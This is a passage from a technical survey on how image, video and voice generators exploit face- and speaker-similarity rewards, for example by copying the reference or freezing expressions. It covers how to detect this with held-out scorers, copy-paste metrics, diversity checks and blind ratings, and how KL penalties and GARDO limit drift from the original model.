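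Raising the ratio from 1 to 10 lowered similarity by 0.027 and cut the hacking rate by 42 percentage points. Raising it again to 100 lowered similarity by another 0.057, about twice as much, and cut the rate by one point. The best ratio may well differ for another generator, and with only three nonzero settings it is unclear where between 1 and 10 the stiff faces disappear.

The 7% of the original model's videos that Gemini judged stiff can't be the result of reward hacking, because nobody had trained that model on a face score. Either those videos are stiff for other reasons or Gemini misjudged them. The final method's rate is only 3 points higher. If the rates cover all 600 test scenes, that is 60 videos against 42, a difference that could be chance. The jump to more than half is far too large to be chance, although Shen and colleagues don't report how often people agree with Gemini's verdicts.

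### Checks by people, by other methods and by a second recogniser

In the user study, 96 volunteers compared the final method only with the original models. It won on identity and roughly tied on the rest. The volunteers did not rate the versions without the pool or without the penalty, so the conclusion that these were worse is based on Gemini's judgments and sample images. Answers about agreement with the text and amount of motion could have revealed a frozen face, but the study included no question directly about expression.

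Automatic measures of video quality barely changed. The share of videos with strong motion fell slightly on all three generators, from 8.93 to 8.31 on Alibaba's in-house model, from 27.79 to 27.26 on the smaller Wan 2.2 and from 19.45 to 19.17 on the larger one. Some remaining tendency to copy would lower this share.

Shen and colleagues also trained the larger Wan model with three other methods, all of which gave clearly lower face similarity than IPRO's 0.6942. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, reached 0.6284. GRPO reached 0.6334, and ordinary training on real videos with an added face-similarity loss reached 0.6392. The researchers suggest that GRPO struggles because the videos generated from one photo and prompt are so alike that comparing them yields little information.

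However, this comparison uses the same measure on which the stiffest versions scored highest, and it doesn't include hacking rates. The faces from GRPO's version could be as lively as those from the strong-penalty version, which has nearly the same similarity, or they could be less lively. The results show that IPRO raises the score further within this setup, but not that it balances likeness and expression better.

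Similarity rose by almost the same amount under a second face recogniser, CurricularFace (from 0.5805 to 0.6989), as under ArcFace (from 0.5780 to 0.6942). If the generator had learned patterns that fool only ArcFace, the gain under CurricularFace should have been smaller, so this is good evidence against that kind of scorer error. Shen and colleagues report this check only for the original model and the final method. It probably would not have exposed the stiff versions, because any recogniser would match a copied face to the right person. A measure of copying has to compare the output's similarity to the reference image with its similarity to other photos of the same person.

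They also tried rewarding each frame for matching the one before it, which raised similarity only from 0.6942 to 0.6961. They point out that such a reward can spread mistakes, because once a face starts to drift, the next frame is rewarded for matching the drifted face. The pool avoids this because it stays fixed. Some methods for still images, including PuLID, WithAnyone and UMO, add comparisons with other images, and work on face restoration updates the scorer during training.

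### Cloning a voice from one recording

In voice cloning, a generator receives a short reference recording and a new text, and has to speak the text in the recorded voice. Playing the recording back would give a speaker similarity of 1 but the wrong words, so developers usually combine similarity with the word error rate (WER). WER is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a speech recogniser's transcript divided by the number of words in the text, so two mistakes in a 50-word text give a WER of 4%.

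This rules out the crudest copying, which is an advantage over faces, but the generator can still copy the way the person happened to speak in the recording. *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a matched-pair test of this, in which the same person read the same sentence twice, once in their default style and once in another. The reference was a default-style recording. Every other style lowered the similarity, by 0.019 for clear enunciation and 0.310 for whispering. The default reading scored higher in 99.7% of the whispering pairs and 93.9% of the laughter pairs.

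A generator trained on the speaker-similarity score would lose reward nearly every time it followed an instruction to whisper. Drama 3 therefore leaves out that reward and uses a learned preference model that also receives the instruction. This model rated the whispered reading higher in 62.2% of pairs when the script called for whispering and in 10.6% when it did not. The test used existing recordings, so it shows an incentive to ignore the requested style but not how a trained generator would behave.

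### How the scores are combined

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *F5R-TTS*, used a weighted sum,

$$R=\lambda_W(1-\text{WER})+\lambda_S\,s,$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the speaker embeddings of the generated and the real recording. They trained a flow model with GRPO and a KL penalty. *SwanVoice* (2026) gives the plain average of $s$ and a pronunciation score, $e^{-\text{WER}}$, which counts errors in speech sounds instead of words.

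Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FlowTTS-GRPO*, found that equal weights don't give equal influence, because a score that varies more between outputs has more effect on training. If similarity typically varies by 0.01 between outputs and predicted audio quality by 0.05, a plain sum gives quality five times the influence. They therefore divide each score by its standard deviation in the batch before adding them:

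$$R=\lambda_1\frac{R_{\text{similarity}}}{\text{std}(R_{\text{similarity}})}+\lambda_2\frac{R_{\text{words}}}{\text{std}(R_{\text{words}})}+\lambda_3\frac{R_{\text{quality}}}{\text{std}(R_{\text{quality}})} .$$

Without this division, quality improved faster and similarity more slowly. The final weights were 1, 1 and 0.4, with the 0.4 applied to quality, because a quality weight of 1 limited the gain in similarity and a weight of 0.2 left quality almost unchanged.

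A sum also lets a high value on one score make up for a low value on another. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) limits this by using a weighted harmonic mean. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a harmonic mean of 0.45, so the weaker score counts for more. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further in a system that rewards speaking style, and sets the whole reward to zero when the rate of wrong characters in the transcript exceeds a limit. This keeps the generator from learning expressive gibberish.

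### Training on one score at a time

Maslov, Borodin and colleagues (2026) show most clearly what each score does. In *RAWD-TTS*, they trained a Russian voice-cloning model without a KL penalty on word accuracy alone, on speaker similarity alone and on both. They then checked the results for each quantity with a scorer that was not used in training.

| Reward | WER, training scorer | WER, held-out scorer | Similarity, training scorer | Similarity, held-out scorer |
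|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.18% | 4.38% | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| Word accuracy only | 2.35% | 3.72% | 0.705 | 0.688 |
| Similarity only | 3.34% | 4.52% | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| Both | 2.42% | 3.76% | 0.748 | 0.724 |

Training on either reward alone improved the quantity it measured and harmed the other, and the held-out scores follow the same pattern. The rise in word errors after training on similarity could be noise, because it is small and each setting was run only once. These rows also show each run at the point where its combined score on the test prompts was highest, which tends to hide damage from longer training.

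*VoiceTTA* (2026), which adapts a generator while it is in use, reports a much larger conflict between similarity and intelligibility. Rewards for similarity and for variation in pitch and loudness gave a similarity of 0.67 and a word error rate (WER) of 7.04, while a reward for intelligibility alone gave 0.43 and 3.10. Using all four rewards together gave 0.64 and 3.12, which restored almost all of the intelligibility with a small loss of similarity.

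Inworld also trained separate models on WER, similarity and predicted audio quality, but evaluated each model only on the measure it was trained on, so the experiment cannot show whether training on one measure made the other two worse. A fourth model, trained on an equally weighted sum of the three, improved on all of them.

Training on similarity alone does not always do harm. In *Beyond Fixed Targets*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted a generator to one speaker at a time from a single recording, using GRPO with similarity as the only reward and a KL penalty. Similarity rose from 0.574 to 0.647, and WER fell from 3.7% to 3.0%. Listeners rated naturalness at 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.83 before training and 4.38 for real speech. The KL penalty may explain why this went better than the Russian experiment, but the generators and the amount of training also differed. Listeners rated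 only naturalness, so a voice stuck in the style of its reference recording could still have scored well.

### What listeners and other encoders found

Sun and colleagues trained against one speaker encoder and evaluated with another. On ordinary Chinese test sentences, similarity measured by the second encoder rose from 0.689 to 0.730, and word error rate fell from 2.01% to 1.48%. They report no listening test.

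When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the open speech model CosyVoice 3 on Chinese and English, voice similarity on the Chinese test rose from 0.830 to 0.859 under the encoder used in training and from 0.777 to 0.804 under one not used in training. For each language, 10 native speakers compared 30 samples from the fine-tuned model with samples from the original, and preferred the fine-tuned model both overall and for the likeness of the voice. The rate of wrong characters in Chinese rose slightly, from 1.20% to 1.26%, even though the training also rewarded correct words.

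They conclude that training did not hack the reward model. The held-out encoder's scores support that conclusion insofar as hacking means exploiting the scorer's errors. They provide little evidence about whether the model copied the reference's manner of speaking, because that would raise similarity under both encoders, just as a copied face scores well with two face recognisers. The listeners' preference is stronger evidence that the outputs did not get worse, but the test did not include instructions to whisper, laugh or otherwise depart from the reference.

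### Whether anyone has shown hacking of speaker similarity

Hacking is well documented for other speech rewards. According to *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), training on a single predictor of audio quality drove that predictor's score towards the maximum, while scores from held-out judges and a human listening test got worse. An equally weighted mix of predictors resisted this. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) reports that training on recognition accuracy without a KL penalty produced severely drawn-out speech, which the penalty largely prevented. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* uses a later round of training on preferences to restore variation in rhythm and intonation, which suggests that the earlier rewards had flattened it.

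The evidence is thinner for speaker similarity. Wang and colleagues write that training on a single reward often leads to hacking at the expense of other measures, but give no results for such a run. Ren and colleagues likewise present hacking as a risk to guard against. Maslov and colleagues did measure a trade-off, and caution that automatic scores cannot rule out reward exploitation. None of these studies reports that listeners judged a generator trained on similarity alone to be worse than the original model, so hacking in the strict sense is a reasonable fear but has not been established.

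One comparison in Wang and colleagues' results does suggest that similarity scores have risen past the point where they measure identity. Under the held-out encoder, real recordings of the same speakers score 0.755 in Chinese and 0.734 in English. CosyVoice 3 was already above the Chinese figure before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning raised its English score from 0.701 to 0.743, which is also above the figure for real recordings. Since a clone cannot be more like a person than that person is, the extra similarity must come from something that varies between two real recordings of one speaker, such as the microphone, the room or the delivery. A generator whose score keeps rising is probably copying more of it.

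## How to detect that a score has been exploited

The training score rises whether the outputs improve or the generator exploits the scorer's weaknesses, so a developer needs other checks to tell the two apart, and each of these misses at least one common failure. It makes sense to run the automatic checks that need little compute on every saved version of the generator, and to have people review only the few versions that pass.

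### Held-out scorers

A held-out scorer measures the same quantity as the training score but is not used in training. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* plots a held-out scorer's rating against the training score at each stage of training. If the outputs are improving, the curve should keep rising. A falling curve is a clear warning, but a flattening one is weaker evidence because the held-out scorer may be near the top of its useful range.

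That study used PickScore to check generators trained on HPSv2, and HPSv2 to check those trained on PickScore. For generators trained on the aesthetic predictor, it used ImageReward, which also takes the prompt into account. A fall in the ImageReward score could therefore mean that the aesthetic predictor scored beauty incorrectly or that the generator had stopped following the prompt.

A held-out scorer can expose errors peculiar to the training scorer, but not those the two share. HPSv2 and PickScore both build on CLIP, so they probably share many errors. This may be why the version of FLUX that Wang and colleagues trained on HPSv2 beat the original on three other scorers even though its colours were visibly garish. A held-out scorer is most useful if its underlying network and training data differ from those of the training scorer.

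### A test with three face recognisers

*One Image Is Enough* (Pinon, Orsini et al., 2026) animates a person from a single photo and a sequence of poses. For each new person, an image generator makes eight candidate pictures in each of five poses. ArcFace picks the candidate in each pose that it scores as most similar to the photo, and the video model trains for five steps on the chosen pictures. The video model receives no gradient from ArcFace, but ArcFace selects its training pictures, so the model could still learn a pattern that raises the ArcFace score without improving the likeness.

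The finished videos were rescored with two recognisers that were not used in the selection. Face similarity was higher than with the original model by 0.035 under ArcFace, 0.059 under FaceNet512 and 0.067 under SFace.

The gain was smallest under ArcFace, but it should have been largest there if the chosen pictures had contained patterns that raised only the ArcFace score without improving the likeness. For example, if the real improvement added 0.03 under every recogniser and such patterns added another 0.03 under ArcFace, the gain would be 0.06 under ArcFace and 0.03 under the others.

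This argument assumes that a given improvement raises all three scores by a similar amount, but some recognisers can spread their scores more widely than others. If the same real improvement raised the ArcFace score by 0.02 and the FaceNet512 score by 0.06, the ArcFace score could have a further false gain of 0.015 and still show the smallest total gain.

Pinon and colleagues avoided the problem in a second test. They had FaceNet512 choose from the same candidates, then trained another version on its choices. Seven of the 12 choices differed from the original ones.

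| Recogniser that scores the videos | Original model | ArcFace chose the pictures | FaceNet512 chose the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.724 |
| FaceNet512 | 0.722 | 0.786 | 0.778 |
| SFace | 0.626 | 0.704 | 0.704 |

Each row uses only one recogniser, so differences in scale no longer matter. The ArcFace version leads by 0.007 in the ArcFace row and by 0.008 in the FaceNet512 row. If choosing pictures with a recogniser inflated that recogniser's score, the lead would be larger in the ArcFace row, so these results show no such inflation.

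To make the comparison fair, every recogniser received the same crop of each face, and a frame counted only if a face was detectable in all versions. Otherwise a version that distorted faces beyond detection would have been scored only on its better frames. The table's results differ slightly from the gains quoted earlier because the table covers 30 frames and the earlier gains cover 33.

All these frames come from three videos, so the evidence is limited. The result also doesn't carry over to direct reward backpropagation, because choosing the best of eight candidates exploits a scorer much less than hundreds of updates along its gradient would.

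Nor could this test have exposed copying, since every recogniser gives a copied face a high score. Adding a fourth would not have helped.

### Finding the right individual among lookalikes

A similarity of 0.9 to the reference image means little if other individuals score 0.92. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests identity by retrieval. It uses a generated image as a query, ranks a gallery of real photos by similarity to it, and checks how near the top the photos of the right individual appear. Each gallery holds about ten similar-looking subjects with about ten photos each, and none of these photos served as a reference image.

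One study tested seven personalisation methods on animals, birds and cars. Ordinary CLIP similarity was around 0.8 for all seven, which suggested that they preserved the subject about equally well. With an encoder trained to tell individual animals apart, however, the mean average precision for generated images of animals was 0.35 across the seven methods, compared with 0.79 for real photos and about 0.14 for a random ranking of the gallery. One generated zebra had almost perfect CLIP and DINO similarity to the reference but the wrong stripes.

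The real photos also test the encoder. With CLIP as the encoder, real photos of animals reached only 0.485, so a low result for a generator could have been due to CLIP as much as to the generator.

Retrieval catches a generic lookalike that pairwise similarity would accept, but neither method detects copying. A pasted animal has all the right markings, so it matches other photos of that animal better than photos of similar animals. Kilrain and colleagues show that copy-pasted subjects get almost perfect scores, and they advise against using the ranking without also checking that the image follows the instructions. They also advise against applying the method to human biometric data without an ethics review.

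### Measuring copying directly

A face copied from the reference image is much closer to that image than to a second real photo of the same person. If the generator has learned the person's identity, the face it produces should be about equally close to both.

*WithAnyone* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced MultiID-Bench, a benchmark of 435 test cases that measures this. Each case consists of a real photo of one to four people, a prompt describing that photo, and a separate reference image of each person. The generator receives the prompt and the reference images but not the real photo.

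Let $g$, $r$ and $t$ be the face embeddings of the generated image, the reference image and the true photo. The metric uses the angles between them, $\theta_{ab}=\arccos(\cos(a,b))$:

$$M_{\text{CP}}=\frac{\theta_{gt}-\theta_{gr}}{\max(\theta_{tr},\varepsilon)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator is positive when the output is closer to the reference image than to the true photo. Dividing by $\theta_{tr}$ adjusts for how different the two real photos are. The difference between two sides of a triangle can't exceed the third side, and this also holds for angles on a sphere, so the result lies between −1 and 1. A perfect copy of the reference image scores 1 and a perfect match to the true photo −1.

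Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.8 between the output and the reference image, 0.5 between the output and the true photo, and 0.5 between the two real photos. The angles are 36.9°, 60° and 60°, so

$$M_{\text{CP}}=\frac{60-36.9}{60}\approx 0.39.$$

The output is closer to the reference image by 39% of the distance between the two real photos. The formula uses angles, and it is easy to put in cosines by mistake. Using $1-\cos$ as the distance would give 0.6 instead of 0.39 in this case.

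A score near zero is good only if the face is also recognisable. A complete stranger's face would probably be at about 90° to both photos and so score 0. Xu and colleagues therefore rank methods on copying only if their average similarity to the true photo exceeds 0.40, or 0.35 for groups. The metric is also unstable when the two real photos are nearly identical. If they are 5° apart, a difference of 2° in the numerator gives a score of 0.4, so the test works better with photos that differ clearly in pose and expression.

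### Current results on MultiID-Bench

These are some of the results for images of one person from *WithAnyone* and *AnyPhoto*. The first row shows the scores a generator would get by returning the reference image unchanged.

| Output | Similarity to the true photo | Similarity to the reference image | Copy-paste metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference image, unchanged | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| InstantID | 0.464 | 0.734 | 0.337 |
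| WithAnyone | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.144 |
| UMO | 0.458 | 0.732 | 0.359 |
| PuLID | 0.452 | 0.705 | 0.315 |
| AnyPhoto | 0.448 | 0.600 | 0.176 |
| GPT-4o | 0.425 | 0.579 | 0.178 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.099 |

InstantID, WithAnyone, UMO, PuLID and AnyPhoto are almost level on similarity to the true photo, but their copy-paste scores differ clearly. UMO, whose reward is face similarity, has the highest copy-paste score of all the generators in the full table. This suggests that such a reward may encourage copying, but the generators differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test that. FLUX.1 Kontext has the lowest copy-paste score in this selection, mostly because its faces resemble the person less.

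Xu and colleagues use similarity to the true photo as their main measure and argue that it penalises excessive copying. The first row of the table suggests that the penalty is weak, since the unchanged reference image scores 0.521, higher than any of the generators. It scores well because real photos of the same person match each other closely. The ablation in *AnyPhoto* confirms this weakness on images of three or four people. The variant with the highest similarity to the true photo, 0.494, also copied the most, with a copy-paste score of 0.518. When prompted for line art, it produced a drawing with what looked like a photographic face pasted in. The final version copied less, scoring 0.186, but was also less similar to the true photo, at 0.424.

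WithAnyone and AnyPhoto remain close in the group tests. For two people, WithAnyone has a similarity to the true photos of 0.405 and a copy-paste score of 0.161, against 0.401 and 0.189 for AnyPhoto. For three or four people, AnyPhoto has slightly higher similarity (0.424 against 0.414) and slightly more copying (0.186 against 0.171). GPT-4o scores 0.445 for similarity and 0.048 for copying on these larger groups, but Xu and colleagues leave it out of the similarity ranking because it appears to have memorised some of the people from television series. Test identities should therefore be people whom the generator can't have memorised.

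Ten people also ranked 230 groups of images, and the metric had a moderate positive correlation with their judgements of copying. The metric is a reasonable warning signal, but a small difference between two generators may not be visible to anyone.

### Metrics of other qualities

The next step is to list what the training score leaves out and measure each item separately, which is the most direct check for an incomplete target. For a face reward, the list might include agreement with the prompt, expression, pose, motion and picture quality. For a voice reward, it would include word errors and speaking style.

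Pinon and colleagues show why one should look at several measures at once. They varied the number of training steps per person and measured face similarity and FVD, a distance between sets of real and generated videos (lower is better).

| Training steps | Face similarity | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.772 | 289 |
| 25 | 0.764 | 353 |
| 50 | 0.820 | 399 |
| 100 | 0.768 | 342 |
| 200 | 0.762 | 292 |
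| 400 | 0.825 | 381 |

The two settings with the highest face similarity also have the two worst FVD values. Someone who looked only at face similarity would choose 400 steps, but Pinon and colleagues chose 5.

A metric for the whole image can miss a failure in a small part of it. In the *AnyPhoto* ablation, the variant that copied most had an aesthetic score of 4.957, compared with 4.960 for the final version. Its CLIP similarity to the prompt was 0.297, against 0.326 for the final version, a noticeable but modest drop given that a pasted face had ruined some of its pictures. Similarly, when Pinon and colleagues drove one person's image with another person's movements, pose accuracy held steady at 0.82, which shows that the body wasn't stuck in the reference pose. But their measure counts a joint as correct if it is within a fifth of the person's bounding-box size of its target, and a smile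 moves the mouth by far less than that. Detecting frozen expressions would require cropping the face and measuring expression there.

This approach can find only the losses that somebody thought to list. A small loss may also be acceptable if it comes with a large gain, and the metrics can't show whether it is.

### Diversity and FID

Mode collapse can be detected only by comparing multiple images. The simplest check is to generate several images per prompt from different starting noise, average the perceptual distance (LPIPS) between them, and compare that average with the original model's.

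A diversity check for an identity reward should compare images that share a reference image but have different prompts. If the generator copies the reference image, these images all have the same expression and pose, so their diversity falls. Diversity across users can still look normal, because each user has a different face.

FID compares real and generated images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their features:

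$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated images. With a single feature, this reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. If real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 gets an FID of 0.25. A generator with the right spread but a mean of 0.5 also gets 0.25. FID therefore reacts to both lost variety and a shift in style, but doesn't distinguish them. It also rises when training succeeds in changing the style on purpose, and copied faces may hardly affect it, since they look like real photos.

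Moore, Gong and Hodgkinson (2026), in *Sculpting NeRF Geometry*, used a control model to interpret a rise in FID. They fine-tuned EG3D, which generates 3D faces, with a 3D shape scorer trained on one researcher's choices. FID rose from 4.09 to 6.66, but it also rose to 5.34 in a control model trained the same way without the reward. About half of the increase therefore came from further training, and without the control they would have attributed all of it to the reward.

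### Drift and collapse in a face generator

The 3D faces' score might still have risen because the generator now produced different people, or because every face had moved towards a smooth average one. The second possibility was a serious concern because the average face scored 17.9, while the original model's ordinary faces averaged 5.8. The fine-tuned faces averaged 18.6, so the score alone couldn't rule out such a collapse.

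To test the first suspicion, Moore and colleagues compared faces of matching identity. They generated 5,000 faces with the fine-tuned generator and 500 with the original, then used a face recogniser to find the closest match for each of the 500. Only 24 pairs reached their minimum similarity of 0.80. In all 24, the fine-tuned face scored higher, by 11.9 on average. The average gain for faces generated from the same random input was 12.9, so a change of identity explains little of that gain. Because this control uses the training scorer, it cannot show that the shapes are better.

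To test for collapse, they took 100 random inputs and compared each fine-tuned shape $x_{\text{new}}$ with the original one $x_{\text{old}}$ and the average face $x_{\text{avg}}$. The following number gives how far a shape has moved towards the average:

$$\alpha=\frac{(x_{\text{new}}-x_{\text{old}})\cdot(x_{\text{avg}}-x_{\text{old}})}{\|x_{\text{avg}}-x_{\text{old}}\|^2}.$$

This measure is 0 if none of the shape's movement is toward the average face and 1 if the shape has moved all the way there. Moore and colleagues found 0.22 when they compared depth maps and 0.33 when they compared the generator's full 3D density. The fine-tuned shape was closer to the original than to the average face in 98 of the 100 cases by depth map and in 93 by density.

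These results rule out a complete collapse but not a partial one. If every face moves a third of the way to the average, the differences between faces also shrink by about a third. Measuring the distances between different fine-tuned faces would show how much variety remains. The rendered faces before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.84, so identity drifted somewhat, but most faces should still be recognisable.

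### When scorers disagree

An average score can rise even when some images get worse. If 90 images gain 0.03 on a held-out scorer and 10 lose 0.07, the average still rises by 0.02. Comparing scorers image by image can expose these losses without new annotation. A person can then inspect the outputs whose training score rose most while another score fell. Some methods also use disagreement between scorers during training to decide where to restrain the generator.

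Moore and colleagues compared 100 faces before and after fine-tuning. The scorer used in training rated all 100 as improved. Reward3D, which rates pictures of an object from four viewpoints, rated 77 as improved, and MVReward, which also scores rendered views, rated only 39 as improved.

When scorers disagree, that doesn't show which one is wrong. MVReward gave the faces negative scores before and after fine-tuning, and Moore and colleagues suspect that it wasn't trained on images like these. Reward3D needs a text prompt, and Moore and colleagues used the same description for every face. A developer can find such problems in advance by running the outside scorer on matched pairs with a known right answer. Agreement isn't conclusive either if the scorers share a base network or training data.

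### Vision-language judges

A vision-language model can check for a specific symptom, as when Shen and colleagues had Gemini look for stiff faces. It can also check for things that no dedicated metric measures, such as whether a person is laughing or whether a drawing contains a photographic face. To show how often it raises false alarms, it should also rate some real images and outputs from the generator before fine-tuning, without being told which is which.

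Xu and colleagues report that models used as judges have a limited ability to tell individuals apart and give more weight to pose, expression and background. On OmniContext, a benchmark that relies on such a judge, FLUX.1 Kontext scored 8.60 out of 10 for keeping the subject consistent and InstantID scored 5.49. On MultiID-Bench, which measured identity with face recognition, InstantID scored much higher than FLUX.1 Kontext, at 0.464 against 0.324. The two benchmarks use different images, but that alone can't easily explain such a large reversal.

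Kilrain and colleagues found the same weakness with pets. In one example, the generated images of a beagle lack the distinctive spot on its head, but GPT-4o still gave them a high score for preserving the subject. It is better to measure identity with a recogniser and use the judge to assess what the recogniser does not measure.

A judge that helped to train the generator no longer counts as independent.

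### Blind comparison by people

Raters should compare the versions that pass the other checks with the original model, without knowing which is which. They should see both outputs for the same prompt in random order, with the reference image alongside if identity matters. For a face generator, they should also be asked whether the expression fits the prompt, because general questions about quality might not reveal copying from the reference image.

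Moore and colleagues showed 17 people 40 pairs of face shapes, each with one shape from before fine-tuning and one from after. Of the 680 answers, 506 favoured the fine-tuned shape, 141 favoured the original and the rest favoured neither. This is good evidence that the scorer had picked up more than one researcher's taste, even though it had learned from only that researcher. But the participants saw only the shapes, not the rendered pictures, so their answers can't be used to check the loss of picture quality that FID had suggested.

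Pinon and colleagues had 34 people rate videos without knowing which method had made them. Their method received 4 or 5 out of 5 for appearance in 93% of ratings, compared with 38% for the original model. It also led in separate ratings of pose, background and overall quality. A rigid copy of the reference image would have scored badly on pose, so the pose ratings partly test what the three recognisers couldn't.

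People who compare one pair of images at a time can't notice that a version's outputs all look alike, so some questions should show a grid of images from each version. Small panels are also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for 100 independent votes, and votes from the same person or about the same image are not fully independent.

### A monitoring protocol

Before training, the developer should assemble a fixed set of prompts, reference images and starting noises that training never uses, with a second real photo of each person. The scorer should also pass a test on matched pairs that are as hard to judge as the ones it will face in training. One scorer that Moore and colleagues rejected picked the better shape in 83% of all test pairs. But many of those pairs included an unusually clean face, and on the remaining pairs its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.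 When they trained on scorers like this without capping the reward, the noses of the generated faces grew towards the camera.

Developers should ideally keep at least two scorers out of training. They will use the first to choose among saved versions of the model, which favours versions that happen to suit that scorer's errors, so the second should stay unused until the end. They should also measure the original model on every check, repeat the measurement with different starting noise to see how much the results vary by chance, and write down acceptable limits before seeing the fine-tuned model's results, because limits set afterwards tend to be chosen to fit them. A control run without the reward is also worth doing if there is enough computing power.

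The automatic checks are run on the fixed set for each version saved during training. The log below uses invented numbers for a generator trained on ArcFace similarity. The similarities come from a held-out recogniser, which gives the two real photos of each person an average similarity of 0.52. Diversity is the LPIPS distance between images of the same person generated from different prompts. For simplicity, the copy-paste scores are calculated from the average similarities.

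| Updates | Similarity to the reference image | Similarity to the second photo | Copy-paste metric | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Both similarities rise throughout, even though the recogniser was not used in training. After 200 updates, similarity to the reference image rises by another 0.17 but similarity to the second photo by only 0.02, while diversity drops sharply. A developer who had set limits of 0.20 for copying and 0.55 for diversity would stop training at 300 updates and keep the version from 200. A full log would also include agreement with the prompt, picture quality, FID and the images on which the scorers disagree most.

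Training should stop when a measure passes its limit by more than chance would explain, or when the held-out score no longer rises with the training score. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* notes that early stopping usually depends on someone inspecting the images, which doesn't scale well. Written limits reduce that work, but someone should still look at a random sample from each version, since the limits cover only the failures the developer expected.

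The developer then scores the last version within the limits with the second held-out scorer and has raters compare it blind with the original model. If it loses, the developer should test an earlier version on new prompts with new raters, or keep the original model.

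## Keeping the generator close to the original model

A developer who finds that the generator is exploiting flaws in a score can change the reward or limit how far training moves the generator from the original model. The usual limit is a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from the original model's.

### What a KL penalty does

For a given prompt, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces image $x$, and $p_0(x)$ the probability that the original model does. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

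$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} .$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and large when the generator often produces images that the original model almost never made. With the penalty, training maximises

$$\sum_x p(x)\tilde R(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),$$

where $\tilde R$ is the score and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the original model. The best possible distribution is

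$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the score, which gives $\tilde R(x)=\beta\log\big(p^*(x)/p_0(x)\big)+\beta\log Z$, and put the result into the objective. The terms with $p_0$ cancel and leave

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $p$ equals $p^*$.

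Suppose the original model produces a flawed image with probability 0.01 and a sound one with probability 0.99, and the scorer wrongly gives the flawed image 1.0 and the sound one 0.5. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the odds of a flawed image are $e^{0.5/\beta}$ times what they were in the original model.

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{0.5/\beta}$ | Share of flawed images | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
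| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | over 99% | 1.00 |

The share changes abruptly because $\beta$ is in the exponent, and halving $\beta$ squares the factor. This may be why stiff faces became so much more common when Shen and colleagues weakened the penalty on their video generator.

Nobody can compute the probability of a finished image directly, so in practice the penalty compares the fine-tuned and original models at each denoising step. If both draw the next image from Gaussians with the same variance, the KL divergence for that step is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice that variance.

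The penalty does not distinguish flawed images from good ones, so it also discourages rare images that are better than the original model's usual output. He and colleagues measured this effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it on prompts for one to nine objects and tested it on prompts for ten, which the original model got right 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, accuracy on ten objects was 28% without a penalty, 27% with $\beta=0.01$, and 9% with $\beta=0.04$.

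### GARDO

GARDO, which He and colleagues published in December 2025, is meant to give the protection of a KL penalty while slowing training less. They argue that only images with misleadingly high scores need a penalty, so the method first has to estimate which images those are.

It does this with two auxiliary scorers, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each image $x_i$ in a batch, let $w$ be the share of the batch that scores lower. The disagreement measure is

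$$U(x_i)=w\big(\tilde R(x_i)\big)-\tfrac12\Big[w\big(\hat R_1(x_i)\big)+w\big(\hat R_2(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

with $\tilde R$ for the training score and $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ for the auxiliary ones. An image that beats 95% of the batch on legible lettering, but only 30% on the aesthetic score and 20% on ImageReward, gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Because the measure uses ranks, the three scorers don't need a common scale.

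GARDO then applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest disagreement, at first the top 10%, or two or three images in a group of 24 for one prompt. The model trains on the rest using the score alone. The penalised share grows by a tenth if average disagreement rises above its maximum over the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth if average disagreement falls below its minimum over those rounds.

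The gate may penalise a plain image with perfect lettering, and it misses any flaw that the auxiliary scorers fail to detect. The aesthetic predictor scored the defective image higher in more than half of Hong and colleagues' 202 test pairs, and it would probably not penalise a sharp, well-lit copy of someone's face.

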